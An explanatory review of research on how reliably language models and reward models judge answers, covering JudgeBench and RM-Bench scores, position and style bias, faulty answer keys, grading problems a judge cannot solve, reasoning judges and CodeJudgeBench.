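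Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how much the filter disadvantages the model that wrote the answers. Claude had scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers but scored only 44.8% on its own. Because 44.8% is again a both-orders score, it could correspond to an average accuracy as high as 72%, so it doesn't mean that Claude preferred its wrong answers.

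Some of the 19.5-point drop occurred because Claude's pairs were also harder for other judges. Comparing the two models on both sets helps separate the effects.

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude was 7.7 points more accurate than GPT-4o at judging GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o was 9.1 points more accurate than Claude at judging Claude's. If judging their own answers lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount, that amount is the average of these two gaps, about 8 points. The remaining 11 points of Claude's drop would then be due to harder pairs. With samples this small, either estimate could be off by about five points.

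Li and colleagues' results for JEV, which wrote none of the answers, show a similar difference in difficulty. JEV got 81.3% right on 270 of GPT-4o's pairs and 70.9% on 170 of Claude's. The mix of subjects does not explain the difference, because weighting the two models' scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match the subjects in Claude's set lowers them by at most about a point.

On this estimate, GPT-4o would have scored about 65% on equally difficult pairs written by another model, and Claude's apparent lead as a judge would disappear. But the own-answer penalty can't explain the modest scores of the reward models or Llama 3.1, because they were judging another model's work. The lower score is still the relevant one when developers use a model to judge its own answers or those of a closely related model, as they often do.

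### What a score below 50% means on RM-Bench

Many judges that score below 50% on JudgeBench may still do better than chance. But reward models can't give inconsistent verdicts, so a score well below 50% on RM-Bench means they systematically rate the wrong answer higher.

Skywork's reward model got 28.4% of mathematics comparisons right when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score about 50%, and bad luck doesn't explain the gap, since the model's score is based on 529 questions and has an interval of about 4 points either way. If Liu and colleagues had reversed every verdict, the score would have been 71.6%, so the verdicts do contain information about which answer is correct. The model also scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style and guessing would again score about 50%.

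A simple model can roughly estimate how much style and correctness each contributed. It assumes that the gap between two answers' scores is the sum of a bonus for correctness, a bonus for the more elaborate style, and noise that follows a bell curve. Accuracy on answers with matching styles then gives the size of the correctness bonus, and the difference in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons gives the size of the style bonus. For Skywork's reward model, the style bonus is about 1.2 times the correctness bonus in chat, 2.1 times in mathematics and 3.5 times in coding. These ratios are rough because the comparisons mix differences in length with differences in formatting.

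So the reward model did detect correctness in mathematics, but a stronger preference for style often outweighed it. Averaging the easy and hard comparisons largely cancels the effect of style and leaves an accuracy of 58% in mathematics and 53% in coding. Both results are poor, but they point to a different fault from the one that 28% suggests. Liu and colleagues warn that such a reward model may mislead the policy, which is worse than teaching it nothing.

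In other tests, style pushes accuracy up. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length. These predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's builders tried to control for length by keeping correct answers no longer than wrong ones, so the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that scores 60% on such a test, where chance is nominally 50%, may have learned only to prefer short answers.

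### Wrong answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, a judge that picks the correct answer is marked wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in the exam collection MMLU contain errors, which include unclear questions as well as wrong keys. The error rate varies by subject and was highest in virology, where 57% of the questions examined had problems. JudgeBench's knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a filtered version of MMLU with more answer options, so these figures are only a guide to the pairs' quality.

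Wrong labels cannot turn a good judge into a near-chance one unless there are a great many of them. If a share *e* of the labels is reversed, a judge with true accuracy *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 6.5% of labels were reversed, a perfect judge would score 93.5%, a judge with a true accuracy of 70% would score 67.4%, and a judge at 50% would still score 50%. About 41% of the labels would have to be wrong for a judge with a true accuracy of 90% to score 57%.

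JudgeBench's filter could concentrate the errors, because a model tends to give different answers to an ambiguous question. At an error rate of 6.49%, about 91 of the 1,400 questions that Tan and colleagues sampled would be faulty. If all 91 had survived the filter, they would make up about a quarter of the 347 remaining questions. Even if all of them had reversed labels, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would still score about 69% on the knowledge pairs.

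The actual rate of wrong labels must be lower, because much stronger judges now agree with nearly all of them. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 disagreed with only 24 of the 350 labels. Unless GPT-6 makes the same mistakes as the answer keys, at most about 24 labels are wrong. If all 24 were in the knowledge category, they would be 16% of its pairs.

Li and colleagues also had a person check the 69 pairs on which GPT-6 and JEV disagreed, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. According to the labels, GPT-6 was right on 60 of these pairs and JEV on nine. The checker sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide on the other 11. Faulty labels therefore made GPT-6 look slightly worse, but they did not create the difference between the two judges.

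### Sensitivity to the prompt

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the instruction is worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged and subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself, so that random variation would not count as sensitivity to wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the effect was about three times as large as on any other task. Their choices between two answers were more stable.

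Li and colleagues reworded the instructions for 48 examples from JudgeBench and two easier tests. JEV changed its verdict on four of them, and no other judge changed more verdicts. The true rate is uncertain with so few examples, but changes on this scale would shift a score by a few points at most, since some would correct errors and others would introduce them.

Prompts have a larger effect on judges that mark one answer at a time. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on 600 question-and-answer pairs. Prompt design rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. In a pairwise comparison, extra strictness applies to both answers and mostly cancels out, but in a verifier it changes both the true and false positive rates, and therefore how many wrong answers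 are accepted.

### What remains after the corrections

There is a strong case that GPT-4o's headline score on JudgeBench is an artefact of the scoring rule. GPT-4o did better than chance, and probably picked the correct answer about two thirds of the time when it saw each pair once. It would have done better on another model's answers of similar difficulty. Several weaker judges with scores in the 30s and 40s were probably above their own chance levels too. Reward models appeared to outperform judges largely because of the scoring rule.

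An accuracy of two thirds is still poor for a judge meant to stand in for an expert. A judge would get the same score by judging one pair in three correctly and guessing on the rest. The corrections also don't remove consistent errors. GPT-4.1 mini and the two Skywork judges preferred the wrong answer in both orders on between 22% and 28% of JudgeBench pairs, and position bias cannot explain those errors.

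The evidence that the models lack the ability to judge these answers is strongest where the both-orders rule doesn't apply, as with PPE's science questions and RM-Bench's coding pairs with matching styles. The coding pairs are the better evidence, because code is unlikely to pass unit tests by luck and the reward models did not write the answers. The reward models scored 48% to 61% on these pairs, which looks like a real inability to tell correct code from incorrect code.

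A judge can also be consistent but fail to change its verdict when it should. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. The judges kept their verdicts 94.5% of the time when an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed them only 31.9% of the time when an edit should have changed the verdict. Checking both orders would not catch this failure. If a developer discarded every contradictory verdict from Skywork's 8B judge, about a third of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

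## Can a judge grade a problem it cannot solve?

The most common explanation for these failures is that judges go wrong on questions they can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares such a judge to a student who grades an exam without the answer key. The evidence supports a weaker version of this idea, since judges are much more reliable on questions they can solve but often do a little better than chance on the others. They can also misjudge answers to coding problems that they solve easily.

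### Grading by solving first

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge without an answer key has to answer a question to grade it, because its only source of truth is its own ability to solve the question.

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers. The judge finds the right one with probability *c*, its mistakes fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong ones, and it accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Its true positive rate is then *c* and its false positive rate is (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1), which gives

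*J* = *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions has a *J* of 0.6, and one that solves 25%, the rate expected from guessing, has a *J* of 0. When a question has very many possible answers, *J* is about equal to *c*.

Assuming that mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options overstates how well a judge can grade, because language models often make the same mistakes. Under that assumption, a judge that solves 40% of four-option questions would have a *J* of 0.2. If 70% of its wrong answers match the wrong answer it is grading, its false positive rate rises to 42% and *J* drops to −0.02. The judge is then no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it solves questions at well above the guessing rate.

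### The same models as solvers and judges

Tan and colleagues looked for a link between solving and judging by asking four of their judges to answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table compares the percentage of questions each model solved with the percentage of pairs it judged correctly under the both-orders rule.

| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
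|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(Tan and colleagues give Llama's solver score in mathematics as 63.27%, which is impossible on 56 questions but is exactly 62 out of 98, the number of reasoning questions. They probably swapped the two categories, so the table uses the other figure.)

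The overall scores for solving and judging are within about two points of each other for three of the four models, and the models rank in the same order on both. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated.

The match between judging and solving scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing gets some pairs right but almost never solves a competition problem, so equal scores don't mean equal ability. GPT-4o's solving score depends on the benchmark's filter, which selects questions GPT-4o answered inconsistently. The judges' prompt also included an instruction to write their own answer first, which encourages grading by solving. Most importantly, similar totals don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

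The categories differ more than the totals. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 16 points better than it solved, and Gemini 27 points better. Claude's gap was only three questions, and Llama's was one. In coding, all four models solved 14 to 38 points better than they judged. Position bias could account for some of this. But even if all of Claude's failures on coding pairs were contradictions, it would average 82% as a judge, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 88% as a solver, where guessing scores about zero.

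A likely reason is that grading by solving works best when the judge can compare two short final answers, such as numbers. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge that has written a correct program still has to find an input on which the program it is grading fails. If it can't run the code, it has to trace each case itself.

### Comparing solved and unsolved questions

Krumdick and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by separating the questions each judge had solved from those it hadn't. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new business and finance questions, which took about an hour each to create. Six models answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers.

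Three analysts with finance degrees graded every answer. They had a correct solution for reference, could use any outside source except chatbots, and had to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The team dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict and formed 604 pairs from the rest, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the six models then judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

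The team measured agreement between judges and analysts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.14 to 57%. These conversions are only approximate for this experiment, because ties change chance agreement.

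Each judge worked with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with a correct answer written by a person. The table gives kappa on the pairs.

| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own answer | Solved: human answer | Unsolved: no reference | Unsolved: own answer | Unsolved: human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
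| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When GPT-4o graded with its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had solved and 0.14 on questions it hadn't. The 95% interval around 0.14 runs from −0.03 to 0.31, so GPT-4o may have done no better than chance on the questions it hadn't solved.

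This contrast exaggerates how much judges normally depend on being able to solve the problem. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.51 on questions it solved and 0.28 on questions it didn't, or about 75% and 64% agreement. Giving a judge its own answer made it more accurate when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, kappa fell for all five judges, although each drop is small compared with the margin of error. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found a similar trade-off in a small coding experiment. In that experiment, a smaller judge also solved a task that a larger one usually failed.

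Without a reference, all five judges agreed with the analysts more often than chance on questions they had failed to solve. A judge that graded only by comparing the candidates with its own wrong answer would reject the correct one, so it could do no better than guess between them. The judges must have learned something from reading the answers, unless they solved some of these questions while judging. That is possible, because the team classed each question as solved or unsolved after only one attempt.

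### What a correct reference answer changes

Giving GPT-4o a correct reference raised its kappa on questions it could not solve from 0.28 to 0.80, close to the 0.86 it reached on questions it could. The questions and candidate answers stayed the same, so most of GPT-4o's difficulty came from not knowing the right answer. Even with a correct reference, Phi 4 and Yi did noticeably worse on the questions they could not solve than on those they could.

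A good reference can matter more than a strong judge. When the judges graded answers one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had 0.52 with its own answers as references. But when they compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Krumdick and colleagues also checked whether it mattered that a human wrote the reference, using questions that GPT-4o had solved. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with references that the team had edited to be subtly wrong, because judges rejected correct answers that didn't match them.

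Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with these MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One calculated a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3 and concluded that the triangle didn't exist. In physics grading, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a false solution made judges' marks much less accurate but did not eliminate their ability to rank the answers. Correct but incomplete references can also mislead judges. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out.

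### How accuracy falls as problems get harder

The difference between solved and unsolved questions leads to a simple formula for a judge's pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

*s* is the share of questions the judge can solve, *a* is its judging accuracy on those questions, and *b* is its judging accuracy on the rest. The table uses *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.55, close to GPT-4o's results in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment when GPT-4o judged using its own answers as references.

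| Share of questions the judge can solve | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 70% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 65.5% |
| 5% | 56.8% |

The judge is the same in every row, and only the questions get harder. An average over mostly easy questions can hide near-chance performance on the hard ones. GPT-4o's kappa with its own answers was a respectable 0.64 overall but 0.14 on the questions it couldn't solve.

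The formula treats *a* and *b* as constants, but they vary. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions, so the formula predicts a pairwise accuracy of 74%. Norman and colleagues measured about 67% when they showed GPT-4o each pair once. The filter may explain the difference, because GPT-4o may solve one of these questions on one attempt and fail on the next, which would lower *a*.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

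The value of *b* could be much higher than 0.55 on problems where checking an answer takes less work than finding one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that a model has to search a large space of possible answers to solve a problem, but has to examine only one answer to check it. Anyone who can check answers can solve the problem by trying candidates until one passes, though this may take impossibly long. The P versus NP question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search.

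A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid, for example, without knowing how to solve the puzzle. It only has to confirm that the grid keeps the given numbers and that every row, column and box contains each digit once.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for this advantage in language models, using 37 models and nine tasks. They measured what they call verifier gain:

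verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver accuracy.

If a solver gets 50% of questions right and 75% of the answers a judge accepts are correct, the gain is 25 points. The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept answering until the judge accepted an answer. Across 144 combinations of solver and judge, this estimate predicted the actual improvements well, especially when the solver had up to ten attempts.

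Four tasks were easier to check than their solver accuracy would suggest and had larger gains: Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Gains were smaller for matrix multiplication, commonsense questions, and exam questions in science and social science. Lu and colleagues argue that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it, and that checking a matrix product has no shortcut like the one for Sudoku.

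Their explanation for facts may be too strong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that models can also have an advantage in checking facts, and that an earlier study found none because the models' training data covered the tested facts well. Recognising a name is often easier than recalling it, so some advantage would not be surprising.

JudgeBench fits the general pattern, since GPT-4o was much better at judging than solving in mathematics but only two points better on knowledge questions. On Hard2Verify, a later benchmark of very hard mathematics, models also verified at higher rates than they solved. Coding is the exception in JudgeBench, and Lu and colleagues included no coding tasks.

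In their experiments, judges were still generally more accurate on tasks that models solved more often. But models gained little on any task from judging their own answers. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in the same family. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers more closely resembled their own, as we would expect if similar models make the same mistakes.

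### The link is clearest at medium difficulty

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested whether better solvers are better judges at every level of difficulty. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with 64 attempts per problem, and then judge samples of each other's answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Each judge's score was the average of two rates: the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of incorrect answers it rejected. Random guessing would score about 50%.

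Over all problems, judging accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with solver accuracy. But the relationship changed when the team looked at narrower ranges of difficulty:

- **Hard problems:** Better solvers were hardly better judges. On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a judging accuracy of about 70%.
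- **Medium problems:** When the average success rate was between 40% and 50%, the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- **Easy problems:** Some judges with almost perfect solver accuracy still differed in judging accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points.

The mixture formula therefore describes medium problems best, but even there the table above probably exaggerates how much solving a problem improves judging accuracy. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model that solved about 50% of medium mathematics problems judged with about 70% accuracy, and one that solved about 80% judged with about 75% accuracy. That difference is roughly half what the formula predicts with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.55.

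As problems got harder, judges rejected more of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected had no clear trend. The judges' written explanations suggest a reason. They often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the given answer, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct one. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting correct answers to hard problems, so its other rejections must have had other causes.

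A judge that grades by solving the problem itself can even score below chance. Suppose it gets a three-option question wrong. It will then reject every correct answer. If its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options, it will also accept half of the wrong answers and score 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why their judges scored below 50% on hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options. The effect is much weaker with ten options and disappears in mathematics, where answers are open-ended.

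### Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot

The formula also doesn't account for which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the gap.

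Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic slips or never reached a final answer. A stronger model might overlook one case, reason consistently from that mistake and produce a well-organised solution with the wrong answer. A judge can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, which probably helps judges do better than chance on problems they can't solve. If so, this advantage will shrink as the models they judge improve. Judges that reason at length also had difficulty with strong models' errors, although they caught more errors on easier problems.

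### What judges rely on when they cannot solve the problem

A judge that can't follow the mathematics may still recognise which answer came from the stronger model. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of answers from models of different ability. When exactly one answer was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the correct one. It sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

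Preferring the stronger model's answer is a sensible way to guess. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems and another solves 30%, and their successes are independent. When only one of them is right, it will be the stronger model 90% of the time, so a judge could reach that score on these pairs without checking any of the mathematics. This shortcut doesn't work when the same model wrote both answers, as in JudgeBench and in reinforcement learning.

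Stephan and colleagues suspected that judges were responding to the way stronger models write. They trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from either the words in the answers or the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers were right 70% to 75% of the time. This doesn't prove that writing style caused the verdicts, because wording can also reflect how easy the question was or whether the reasoning was sound.

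Judges' preference for stronger models makes them better at ranking models than at choosing answers. The large judges consistently identified the better of two models. But when Stephan and colleagues used judges to choose between the two models' answers, the best average improvement over the stronger model alone was about one percentage point. On average, they did at least as well when the judge wrote a third answer and they took a majority vote of the three.

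Some grading errors have little to do with a judge's ability to solve the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI judges' marks with experts' marks on students' mathematics solutions. The judges tended to be lenient when a solution looked plausible or had the right final answer. In two of the paper's examples, the judge identified the student's main mistake but still gave too high a mark.

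## Do judges that reason before deciding do better?

Judges that reason at length before deciding do far better on most of the expert-hard pairs that GPT-4o judged poorly. A reasoning judge can solve the problem itself, test each answer on an example and recheck a doubtful step before it gives a verdict. Tan and colleagues tested early reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on JudgeBench, using the same longer prompt they had given GPT-4o.

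| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o1-mini | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
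| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

These are both-orders scores, so average accuracy was probably higher. For o3-mini at high effort it must have been between 81% and 90%.

The three o3-mini rows are the best evidence that reasoning itself improves accuracy. They use the same model and prompt and differ only in the effort setting, which controls how long the model works before answering. o3-mini got 247 of the 350 pairs right at low effort and 283 at high effort. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the models also differ in size and training data.

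Accuracy improved most on coding, where most of the reward models had scored exactly 50%. At high effort, o3-mini judged all 42 pairs correctly in both orders, though with so few pairs its true accuracy could be as low as 92%. Even so, the result shows that a language model can tell correct programs from subtly wrong ones by reading them.

### Why a missing fact limits the gain

Of the 36 extra pairs that o3-mini got right at high effort, 20 were reasoning pairs and only 7 were knowledge pairs, although JudgeBench has far more knowledge pairs. At high effort it still failed on 67 pairs, 50 of them knowledge pairs.

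A likely reason is that reasoning works with information the judge already has. A logic puzzle about which neighbour owns which pet includes every fact needed to solve it, so a judge with enough time can test one arrangement after another. Similarly, a judge can trace a program line by line. But if a question depends on what a particular court decided, and the judge never learned that, more reasoning won't supply it. The judge can only rule out options that conflict with other information it has.

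DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this explanation. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length, by 16 points on reasoning pairs and 29 on coding pairs, but scored 3 points lower on knowledge pairs.

The knowledge category tests more than recall, though. It includes physics and chemistry problems that need calculation, where longer reasoning should help. Lucky guesses and faulty answer keys may also explain some of the failures.

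### Scores in 2026

The strongest judges now get more than 90% of JudgeBench pairs right. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 93% in Li and colleagues' test, disagreeing with 24 of the 350 labels. The benchmark therefore has little room left to separate the best judges.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models on 154 JudgeBench pairs, drawn from a pool of 617 that must include both the pairs written by GPT-4o and the harder pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge saw each pair once, so chance is 50% and the scores are not comparable with those from tests that show each pair in both orders.

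| Judge | Parameters (billions) | JudgeBench, one order |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2,800 | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,700 | 71.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32 | 60.4% |

With 154 pairs, each score could be off by 4 to 8 points, so the order of the top three is unreliable. The larger gaps are real, and model size does not explain them, since Qwen3.5-4B beat a model a hundred times bigger by 14 points.

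Much of the pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps judges, since Llama 4 and other models that answer without long reasoning scored in the 60s. But Cao and colleagues were studying why judges disagree, and their experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, a reasoning model, did badly, though this may be partly because verdicts in the wrong format counted as errors. On another test in the same study, it scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

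Formatting also misleads the newer judges much less. Cao and colleagues used only the RM-Bench comparisons that pair a plain correct answer with a longer, formatted wrong one. Kimi-K3 got 83.6% of these right and Qwen3.6-27B got 80.1%. The best reward model of 2024 averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons.

### CodeJudgeBench

A perfect score on 42 coding pairs is weak evidence of how well a judge handles harder code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to 1,055 programming-contest problems. Models stronger than GPT-4o, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers, and unit tests or known outputs determined which were correct.

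The judges had three tasks. In code generation, they chose between two programs for the same problem. In code repair, they also saw a faulty program with its error message and chose between two attempts to fix it. In test generation, they chose between two unit tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should produce. Jiang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so chance is 50%.

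| Judge | Reasons at length | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
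| Skywork-Critic-70B | No | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |

The last two judges are 70-billion-parameter Llama models trained specifically to judge. Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model about a ninth of their size, beat both by more than nine points on average. Its advantage was on programs and repairs, but on unit tests it was close to chance, like the judges that did not reason at length.

The scores of the non-reasoning judges also support the 2024 finding that judges perform near chance. The scoring rule averages the two orders, so it can't explain these scores, and the sample is large. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only 58% of the program pairs correctly.

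Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 70% of its own. Qwen3-32B, which wrote neither set, scored 83% on Claude's pairs and 67% on Gemini's, so most of the difference does not come from models judging their own work. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, or the problems on which it is inconsistent may be harder.

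Judges that reasoned were still affected by the order of the answers. For some, accuracy changed by as much as 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. A 14-point change means that swapping the order changed the judge's verdict on at least 14% of pairs. The direction of the bias also varied. Qwen3-32B did better on programs when the correct one came first, but better on repairs when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

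In a later version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also renamed variables and added misleading comments, neither of which affects whether a program works. All the models were sensitive to these changes. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), similar edits lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before judging, by up to 26.7 points. Longer variable names and comments declaring the code correct made judges more favourable, and larger models were not reliably more resistant.

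Reasoning judges also did worse when they rated programs one at a time than when they compared two directly. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a separate score from 1 to 5 for each program, about half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. Breaking the ties at random would give 69% accuracy, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers use pairwise comparisons for code. Pairwise comparison is the better choice if every pair needs a verdict, but separate scores were more trustworthy when they differed, because the correct program then scored higher 86% of the time.

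### Where more reasoning made no difference

Extra reasoning helps a judge least when its decision doesn't depend on steps it can check. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten reasoning models mark answers correct or incorrect at low and at default effort. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at default. Most of the items were easy, which left little room for improvement, but default effort didn't help on the ambiguous ones either (64.5% at low effort, 64.2% at default).

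Reasoning can even make judgments worse. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on long documents with its reasoning switched on and off. It scored the judge by rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge's ranking matches the reference ranking exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. With a rubric to follow, the judge's average correlation across four measures was 0.56 without reasoning and 0.45 with it. Nearly all of the drop came from the content rating, where the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.39. Reasoning helped slightly on two of the other measures. This is one odd result from one model, so it is a reason not to assume that reasoning always helps, but it isn't evidence that reasoning usually hurts.

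### How developers train a reasoning judge

Most of the judges described so far are general models with a prompt. Developers can also train a model to judge, using reinforcement learning on pairs for which they already know the better answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The judge reads a question and two answers and writes several separate critiques, each ending in a verdict.
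2. A program compares each verdict with the known label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program calculates each critique's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group.
4. Training makes every token of a critique with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the judge for drifting too far from its starting point.

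The advantage of critique *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)/σ,

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, *R̄* is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the judge writes eight critiques and six reach the right verdict. The average reward is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so each correct critique gets an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one gets −1.73. If all eight reach the same verdict, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

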